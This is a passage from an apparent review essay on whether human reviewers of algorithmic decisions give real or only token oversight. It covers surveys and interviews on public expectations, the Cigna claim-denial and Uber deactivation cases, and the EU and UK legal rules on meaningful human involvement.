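Fairness and blame ratings are harder to compare because people usually rate fairness when they first hear of a procedure, and blame after something has gone wrong. An officer who promises care could raise the fairness rating and later be blamed for not delivering it. Both reactions may come from a belief that a person with the final say ought to do the work. Participants rated the official who usually relied on the algorithm as less fair than the one who always made his own analysis, and those who thought the judge should have used his own judgement blamed him more.

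Researchers could isolate the effect of accountability by keeping the reviewing officer's work the same and varying only what happens to him if he is wrong. Some participants would read that the officer signs each decision and faces discipline for wrongful refusals, and others that he is anonymous and faces no consequences. They would rate the procedure's fairness, learn of a mistake, and then rate the fairness again, along with how much they blame the officer, the bank and the software company. If accountability makes decisions seem fairer, participants who read about the accountable officer should give higher fairness ratings than the others before they learn of the mistake. If their ratings are no higher at that point, but they blame the bank less afterwards, the officer is serving as a crumple zone.

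## Interviews and surveys on what people expect of a reviewer

In most experiments, researchers have participants rate a decision on a scale but don't ask what they imagine the reviewer doing. Interviewers can ask this, but they speak to too few people to show how common any view is. Population surveys cover thousands of people but seldom describe the reviewer's work.

### "Reducing a human being to a percentage"

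For *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues asked 19 people in a small British city to think aloud about 15 invented cases. In each case a computer had decided against somebody, for example by refusing a loan, denying a promotion or freezing a bank account. The researchers varied the explanation of the decision, but no case included a human reviewer.

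Several participants still felt the lack of human involvement. One said there was "no sense of negotiation", and another said sarcastically that being automatically refused a promotion "really makes you feel like a valued employee".

"It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage" takes its title from a participant who objected to judging a man by a 20% chance of success and ignoring his "actual ability". Others also disliked predictions based on what similar people had done. A human reviewer meets this objection only by looking beyond the statistics. A loan officer who refuses everyone whose estimated chance of repaying is below 85% is still judging applicants by a percentage alone. One participant suggested asking applicants more questions or making the algorithm "more complicated", neither of which requires a human reviewer.

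Some participants had no objection. One agreed with refusing a loan to an applicant who already had debts, and another approved of a refusal that came with an explanation of what would have changed the decision.

The complaint about negotiation is hard to capture in a questionnaire. Binns and colleagues considered asking whether people could express their views during the procedure, but left these questions out because people in early tests found them hard to apply to a computer. The online experiments that followed therefore did not measure whether people felt they could express their views, which was one of the things interviewees had found lacking.

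### What people wanted from a civil servant

Before their experiment on holiday rentals, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 21 people who rented out their homes, most of them in the Netherlands or Spain. The interviewees read about an AI system that helped city officials investigate reports of illegal rentals. The researchers counted 19 who judged the decision-maker's ability by whether a human took part, and 13 who judged its benevolence that way. These counts depend on how the researchers read the transcripts, because the interviewers had not asked about ability or benevolence and most interviewees did not say outright what shaped their views.

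Most interviewees were happy for AI to do part of the work. Thirteen mentioned its ability to process data, which they thought useful for a first screening, and 12 mentioned efficiency. They wanted a civil servant as well for several reasons:

- **Checking for errors.** Eight said that civil servants could correct the AI's mistakes. One pointed out that databases go out of date and concluded, "There has to be someone checking."
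- **Discretion.** Eight expected civil servants to understand the "shades" of a case and complete the AI's partial picture.
- **A chance to argue.** Six thought that an AI could not consider the context or discuss the case. One accepted that owners might lie, but still wanted them to have "a chance to at least defend and argue".
- **Empathy.** Three wanted civil servants to be empathetic and polite, and five mentioned qualities such as care and commitment.

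A civil servant with no power over the result could still be polite, but could not correct errors or use discretion. Most of these expectations therefore require a reviewer who can change the result. This fits the later experiment, in which fairness ratings depended more on perceived ability and integrity than on benevolence.

The interviews were less reliable in showing what affects perceived integrity. Twenty interviewees judged integrity by the basis for the decision, and wanted to know which rule they had broken rather than how likely they were to have broken one. But in the experiment, the type of model had no clear effect on integrity ratings, and adding a civil servant raised them. People may not know what influences their judgments, or the experiment's participants may have assumed that a civil servant would ask for proof.

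### Objecting to a wrong decision

*Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses the same 21 interviews, so it adds detail but no independent evidence. Interviewees imagined receiving a letter that accused them of renting illegally. It was a first warning, but it mentioned a possible penalty of up to €21,750 and gave them six weeks to object by phone.

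All the participants wanted to know first why the system had picked them out. They generally preferred a human to review their objection, because they thought that an AI could not change the result and that a human could deal with unusual questions and grey areas. They hoped for a reviewer who would listen and sympathise, and many thought the reviewer should also be an expert in AI, a combination that few housing officials or loan officers can offer.

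One interviewee contrasted such a reviewer with a "nameless bureaucrat who doesn't really deal with my issue". Some assumed that a public authority would take particular care over wrong accusations, but a few saw objecting as a fight with someone who had more power and knowledge than they did. Many therefore wanted a third party with legal and technical knowledge to mediate, so a human reviewer employed by the city would not have satisfied them.

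Interviewees broadly agreed that correcting the AI's mistakes was not their job, and a few wanted compensation for the time an objection would take. One wanted employees to challenge the AI "before they send you the letter". The information sheet they saw already described such a check, in which a supervisor decides after preliminary research and a field investigation. The interviewee may have overlooked this or taken a wrong accusation as a sign that nobody had checked properly. In either case, people may give an authority little credit for a review they cannot see.

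Interviewees also wanted it to be clear who was responsible. One said that if the city had outsourced the system, the contractor would have to correct it, but the city should answer for it because citizens would not know that. In the car experiments, by contrast, people put much of the blame on the human monitor. But the letter did not name an official who had made a mistake, so interviewees had no obvious individual to blame.

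All the interviewees had a university degree, and a few admitted they would not have read the information sheet outside the interview. Other citizens might ask for less, or find it harder to say what they need.

### Submissions that took human review for granted

In 2019 the Australian government invited comments on draft principles for AI, including that people should be able to challenge an algorithm's use or output. For *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller analysed the 65 published submissions that discussed challenges or remedies. Some called for human review, and one claimed that everyone has a right to "a final determination made by a person". Two academics wanted human review even when a human had made the original decision with an AI's help.

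Most submissions proposed the procedures that already exist for human decisions, such as internal complaints, ombudsmen and courts. Few discussed whether these procedures suit the mistakes that algorithms make. A loan officer who reads an applicant's file may notice that the bank has recorded the wrong income, but is unlikely to notice that the algorithm underrates everyone who has recently changed jobs, because that shows up only across many files. Some submissions said that discrimination is hard to detect from a single case, and recommended audits and independent oversight in addition to appeals.

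Lyons and colleagues add that somebody has to decide what the reviewer should review. The reviewer could check the data, examine how the algorithm works or make a new decision, in which case they need to know which rules to follow. Unless an organisation settles this, promising "human review" commits it to very little.

Some submissions mentioned tired, complacent or biased reviewers, and the difficulty of reviewing large numbers of cases. National Australia Bank warned that a decision remade by a human might not be reproducible. Lyons and colleagues suggest that the other submitters may have preferred human review because it is familiar or because they could not imagine an alternative, but acknowledge that existing procedures may be the best ones. Most of the submissions came from academics and companies, so they are better evidence of what people who might design reviews think than of what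 people who would depend on them expect.

### How many people want a human

Biały and colleagues reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes, of which nearly 60% were surveys and only 12.4% were survey experiments. Much of what policymakers hear about public demand for human review therefore comes from asking people directly.

The most detailed recent British figures are in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey carried out with the Alan Turing Institute. It surveyed 3,513 UK residents from a randomly recruited panel in October and November 2024. They said how comfortable they were with AI making decisions that affect their lives, then chose from a list what would make them more comfortable. One option was procedures for appealing against AI decisions. *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, a summary by NatCen, which ran the survey,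 describes this option as an appeal to a human.

For another question, respondents first read that AI often aims to be faster and more accurate than a human, but that it may not be possible to explain its decisions. They then chose between several statements about accuracy and explanations, including "humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them".

Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a 2026 U.S. survey on whether AI should have the final say over hiring, loans, college admission, parole and medical priority.

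| Survey | Respondents | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute | 3,513 UK residents | Not comfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives | 63% |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | The same | An appeal procedure would make them more comfortable | 65% |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | The same | Humans should always decide and be able to explain | 37% |
| Rutgers University | US adults | Would let AI make the final call without human supervision | Under 10% |

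Demand for an appeal may be growing. *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), the earlier survey, by the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, found that 59% of more than 4,000 adults in Britain wanted clear procedures for appealing to a human. But the share who wanted laws and regulation rose more, from 62% to 72%, so people may want more safeguards of every kind. The two surveys also had different samples, and the earlier one left out Northern Ireland.

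Other surveys are less specific about the human's role. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK thinks about AI* cites the UK government's tracker survey and the Ada Lovelace and Turing work as evidence that people are more comfortable with AI when there are safeguards, such as human oversight, data security and explanations. According to Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025), the Pew Research Center found that 70% of Americans thought AI should help detect financial crime. This does not conflict with the Rutgers result, because AI could help while a human makes every decision.

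### Why surveys show more support than experiments

In the Mechanical Turk experiment, staff review had no detectable effect on perceived fairness, and in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment an official who only sometimes analysed cases added 0.20 points out of seven. These results can be compatible with majorities of 65% or 90%, because neither a survey percentage nor a share of choices shows how strongly people feel. If a reviewer made 65% of people rate a decision 0.3 points higher and did not change the other ratings, the average would rise by 0.65 × 0.3, or about 0.2 points.

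Surveys also let respondents ask for a human reviewer without giving anything up. In the British survey, they could tick as many safeguards as they liked, and choosing an appeal did not make the decision slower or the service more expensive. When they had to choose one statement, after reading that AI might be more accurate, only 37% chose the one saying that humans should always decide. That statement also called for explanations, so the figure partly reflects a wish for those. In choice experiments, which attach an error rate to each option, job seekers valued having a human involved very highly, while people judging visa systems valued it very little.

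Respondents also have to imagine the reviewer, and like the Delft interviewees, they may imagine someone attentive and expert. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants gave lower ratings when they knew that the official did little. "Human supervision" in the Rutgers survey could mean anything from deciding every case to signing a list of refusals, so people who rejected AI without supervision may not have agreed on what they wanted instead.

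Survey wording can also invite agreement. Few people will say a right to appeal would make them less comfortable, and a phrase such as "without human supervision" draws attention to the lack of supervision, which most vignettes do not do. Pollsters could measure the effect of wording by asking half of their respondents whether a person should check every loan decision, and the other half whether a bank may skip the check if its algorithm makes fewer mistakes than its loan officers.

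The survey answers still show that few people are willing to give up human involvement in principle, but they are a poor basis for predicting how much fairer a bank's decisions will seem once the bank hires a reviewer.

### What people believe already happens

Population surveys do not seem to have asked people how much review they believe takes place, and many respondents would have little basis for an answer. In the British survey, only 24% had heard of AI being used to assess whether people will repay a loan, and 18% of its use in assessing eligibility for benefits. The Global Government Forum's *License to build* quotes a member of the public who thought AI was already in use "in a slightly underhand way that we don't always know about".

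The nearest evidence comes from the British survey, in which respondents chose their concerns about each use of AI from a list. Overreliance on technology at the expense of professional judgement was chosen by 57% for loans, 60% for benefits and 64% for cancer scans. This concern is close to a fear of automation bias. Since 65% of the same respondents wanted an appeal procedure, at least a quarter both wanted one and worried about overreliance in benefit decisions. These people may expect more from someone who hears an appeal than from an official who works with the system every day. But the question was about possible drawbacks, so the answers do not show how often people think officials follow the computer unchecked.

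In a June 2026 survey, reported in *Many Americans don’t think they have a say whether AI is used*, Pew Research Center asked Americans how much say they think they have over the use of AI in their healthcare and how much they would like. A survey on human review could use the same pair of questions. A pollster could ask people how many of every 100 refusals recommended by a bank's algorithm they think an officer reads in full, and how many an officer should read. If people guessed 90 and the true number was five, part of the bank's reputation for fairness would rest on a mistake. A bank whose officers read every file would have good reason to publish that fact if people guessed only five.

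## Deployed systems, court cases and legal rules on token review

Organisations seldom publish how many files their reviewers read or how long they spend on each. These figures usually become public when someone leaks them to a journalist or a court demands proof that the review took place.

### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

In March 2023, the American investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna signed claim denials in batches, without having to open the patients' files. An algorithm in a system called PXDX had flagged these claims because the test did not match the diagnosis. Public Citizen's *Pro Publica reports that health insurer Cigna doctors denied 300,000 claims* repeats the main figures from internal records, which show that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One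 medical director denied about 60,000 in a single month. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told the reporters, as quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending three minutes on each file would have taken 15,000 hours, or about 45 doctors working full time for the two months. Review time is better evidence of token review than how rarely a reviewer disagrees with the algorithm, because disagreement may be rare when the algorithm is accurate, but nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds.

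The patients saw only a refusal and an unexpected bill. Consumer Action's *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (2023) reports that the tests typically cost a few hundred dollars. Former employees said Cigna knew that many patients would pay rather than appeal, so a low number of appeals did not show that patients thought the denials were fair.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. A former official who helped design PXDX told ProPublica that his team thought it "might fall into a legal gray zone" but that the company's lawyers approved it.

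Patients sued Cigna within months. According to Crooks and Liars (2023), a news blog, one plaintiff's doctor had referred her for an ultrasound because of a suspected risk of ovarian cancer, and another's had ordered a test for vitamin D deficiency. The plaintiffs accused Cigna of denying claims "systematically, wrongfully, and automatically", even though Cigna's doctors had signed the denials. Lawyers choose such words to win a case, so the words may not match what the patients felt. In March 2025, a federal judge in California let part of the lawsuit go ahead.

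### Uber's risk team in Krakow

Uber messaged four drivers in Britain and Portugal to say that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud and that the decision was final. Three of the messages gave no details of what the driver had done, according to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati. Uber refused the drivers' requests for an explanation, and they went to court in Amsterdam, where the company has its European headquarters.

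Uber argued that people had made the decisions. It said its software only raised a suspicion of fraud, which a specialised team then investigated, and two team members had to agree before Uber closed an account. According to the Dutch law firm De Clercq, the Amsterdam District Court accepted this as meaningful human intervention in 2021. Soon after the ruling, Uber told Vice that the court had confirmed its processes "have meaningful human involvement".

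On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* quotes the judges as finding no proof that the team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The team worked in Krakow, and Uber had not explained its members' qualifications or level of knowledge. Uber had also not contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. The judges had no figures for how often the team spoke to a blocked driver before deciding, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the judgment.

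The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him or her first. The judges thought this made real human involvement plausible.

The team in Krakow may have examined each case carefully, but Uber could not prove it. Two courts considered much the same description of the team's review and disagreed about whether it was meaningful. A driver who has only a message on his phone has much less information to judge by than the courts did.

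James Farrar of Worker Info Exchange, the group that brought the drivers' case, gave Uber no credit for its two employees, saying that platforms had built unjust systems "with no humans in the loop". Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised its "meaningful human review".

On the same day, the court ordered Ola, a rival taxi platform, to tell drivers how it used earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores" in automated decisions. The court's finding that human review was symbolic concerned only Uber's dismissals. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that Uber failed to comply with the April ruling and that a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties in October 2023.

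A much larger case followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* traces the case to complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. This time the problem was a lack of review rather than token review. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, attributes the fine to a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber blocked drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings.

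Uber disputes this and has appealed. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that it never automated permanent deactivations, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. In September 2026, Uber also rejected the allegations in a new collective action. The drivers' side claims that an algorithm sets their pay and allocates their rides without any human decision (MLex, *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers*, 2026).

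### Police officers who check a face match

Human review has also failed in government agencies, and the best-known case involves the police. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for shoplifting after a facial recognition system matched his photograph to an image from a shop's security camera. He learned of the match when detectives showed him the image during questioning, and he told them it was not him. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, calls the match "clearly incorrect" and attributes the arrest solely to that match.

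The three technology companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it, and so did the police chief. He called the investigation "sloppy" on national television, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time, which means an officer has to reject 24 of every 25 matches. Green thinks the chief and the companies deserved more of the blame because they had chosen the system.

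Williams sued, and in June 2024 the city settled for $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based on a face match alone.

In trials of live facial recognition that Fussey and Murray observed in London, police officers often rejected the system's matches but still accepted too many. Of 42 matches, officers rejected 16 (38%) and thought the other 26 good enough to stop someone, but identity checks confirmed only eight. According to Green, the officers judged matches correct at three times the actual rate. Their review was more than a token step, since they looked at the matches and often disagreed with them. A high override rate can therefore be a sign of attentive review, but it doesn't establish that the reviewers' decisions are accurate.

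### Why other cases stay hidden

Few people who suspect token review get to test that suspicion. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, cites reports that the drivers' union had seen more than 1,000 drivers since 2018 who said Uber had wrongly accused them of fraud. Only four drivers took part in the deactivation case in Amsterdam. The Cigna figures became public only because former employees talked and reporters obtained internal records.

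Cases like these also surface only when review fails. A patient whose doctor read the file and reversed a denial has nothing to sue over, so the cases cannot show how common token review is. They don't isolate token review's effect on the people concerned either, because nobody randomly assigned Uber drivers to real or token review. The drivers had lost their income and faced what they considered a false accusation, and they might have been just as angry if two diligent employees had made the same decision.

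### Where the law draws the line

The Uber drivers relied on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law permits, but even then the person affected usually keeps a right to human intervention. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that lawyers sometimes call Article 22 the Kafka provision, and that organisations and courts made little use of an earlier version.

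The word "solely" could let a company avoid the rule by having someone click "approve". European data protection authorities therefore stated in 2018 that human oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on the Uber and Ola rulings, explains that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. According to Green, European and British regulators also expect reviewers to weigh all the relevant information, and warn that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often.

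*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) says it is almost impossible to prove from outside that a human really made a decision. The Amsterdam judges avoided this problem by expecting Uber to supply the evidence.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on whether calculating a credit score can count as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, but did not specify how strongly the lender must rely on it. So if a bank buys its scores from an agency and its officer nearly always follows them, the officer's signature does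 not necessarily take a refusal outside Article 22.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, including those for credit and hiring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to override the output and to stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit and hiring.

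*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts the two laws. An officer who must approve every refusal is part of the decision, as Article 22 seems to require, but does not protect applicants if he approves without thinking. A supervisor who steps in only when something looks wrong may protect them better. However, the experiments on combined decisions found clearer gains in perceived fairness from an official who decides each case than from a supervisor, so an organisation that wants both to protect applicants and to seem fair may find that these aims conflict.

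Complying with the AI Act doesn't guarantee compliance with the GDPR. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* concludes that an organisation could meet the Act's oversight requirements and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR.

Britain has rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Article 22C, in force since 5 February 2026, entitles a person affected by such a decision to information about it, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest the result. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they provide these safeguards, but stricter rules remain for sensitive data such as health records.

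| Rule | What matters legally | Effect of token review |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Whether a person was meaningfully involved | The decision still counts as automated |
| SCHUFA ruling | Whether the lender draws strongly on the score | Scoring may itself be the automated decision |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Whether people can oversee the system effectively | Oversight may fall short of the required standard |
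| UK GDPR, Articles 22A and 22C | Whether a person was meaningfully involved | The person affected should get the safeguards |

The British rule gives organisations a reason to overstate what their reviewers do, because its safeguards apply only when a decision has no meaningful human involvement. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that the formal presence of a human may be enough to avoid these safeguards. Suppose a bank's algorithm sends uncertain applications to an officer, who also approves its confident refusals without reading them. If a court found meaningful human involvement in the whole process, applicants refused this way would lose their right under Article 22C to have someone look at the decision.

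Under the old rule, the Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, stated in 2020 that a decision does not escape Article 22 "just because a human has 'rubberstamped' it". But *Unequal Uncertainty* points out that the new law leaves the meaning of "meaningful" vague.

In 2020, a Dutch court struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, because it violated the right to private life. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) reports that the judges accepted that a risk report significantly affected people, but declined to decide whether the report was an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

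### Whether reviewers can do what the rules require

All these rules assume that a competent person who takes the job seriously can catch an algorithm's mistakes. Green disputes this. He collected 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

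In his view, none of these approaches works reliably. A ban on solely automated decisions is easy to avoid and does not affect most of the controversial systems, in which a person already makes the final decision. Discretion often makes decisions worse. American judges frequently override recommendations to release defendants and tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. The requirements for meaningful review are also hard to meet. Explanations can make people trust an algorithm more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias but does not remove it.

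Green sees a basic contradiction in asking people to check a system that an agency adopted because it predicts better than they do. He sees a similar contradiction in a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consult a risk score when sentencing because they kept their discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it without the score. But there is no point in using a score that may never change a sentence, and if it may, the judge's discretion does not remove the danger that the score is wrong.

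The evidence is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. He himself cites a study in which child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) report three experiments in the Netherlands with 2,854 people, including 1,345 civil servants. Participants did not follow an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert.

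That does not make them good reviewers, since people can also defer too much to experts. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group, whoever gave it. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the civil servants were more careful because of a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefit cases. If so, reviewers may check more thoroughly after a failure becomes public.

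Green's second charge is that oversight rules give policymakers and the public "a false sense of security", so that agencies can adopt algorithms they should have rejected. He supports this with court rulings and official statements, but did not measure what the public believes. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's study offers some support, since people rated a procedure with an official who only sometimes checked about as fair as a purely human one. But the patients who sued Cigna were not reassured once they knew how little the doctors did.

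He would require agencies to show in writing that an algorithm suits the decision and that any human oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. This would at least produce evidence about reviewers before anyone is harmed.

### Value beyond accuracy

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) extend Green's argument in *Humanwashing*. They define humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing, as using phrases such as "human in the loop" to make a system look good while obscuring what the human does. "Human in the loop" comes from engineering, where a person could watch a remote machine and send instructions back to it. Lending systems usually have no such way to send instructions back. In everyday speech, "in the loop" can also mean only that someone is kept informed.

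Wilson and colleagues propose a test for any claim that there is a human in the loop, which is to ask what effect the human has on decisions and whether there is evidence for it. If there is no evident effect, the claim is probably humanwashing. Uber's claim of meaningful human involvement would have failed this test in 2023, because the company could not show what its team had contributed. The paper has no data on how common humanwashing is, but Wilson and colleagues plan to survey people who work with AI about how often they override it.

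The test has a weakness, because a reviewer might be worth having even if they never change a result. Many people think that nobody should lose a job or a benefit without another person considering the case, and that somebody should have to answer for the decision. Green acknowledges part of this argument, citing Binns's view that justice in individual cases requires human judgement. On this view, much of a reviewer's value doesn't depend on making decisions more accurate.

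The appeal to dignity is a weak defence of token review in these cases. Cigna's doctors did not have to open the files, and Uber's team never contacted three of the four drivers, so it is difficult to see how either could have treated anybody with respect. The fourth driver did get an interview, and that kind of attention might matter for its own sake. That driver still went to court, although one driver's response proves little.

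Accountability holds up somewhat better under token review. In Detroit, officers faced discipline but none was reported for those who had chosen the system, much as Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone would predict. But Cigna had a record of which doctor signed each denial, so reporters could count 60,000 in one month under a single name. Many American states also require an insurer's medical directors to review patients' files, so the signatures let critics hold the company to a specific duty. The signatures did eventually help hold Cigna to account, but only because somebody showed the records to reporters.
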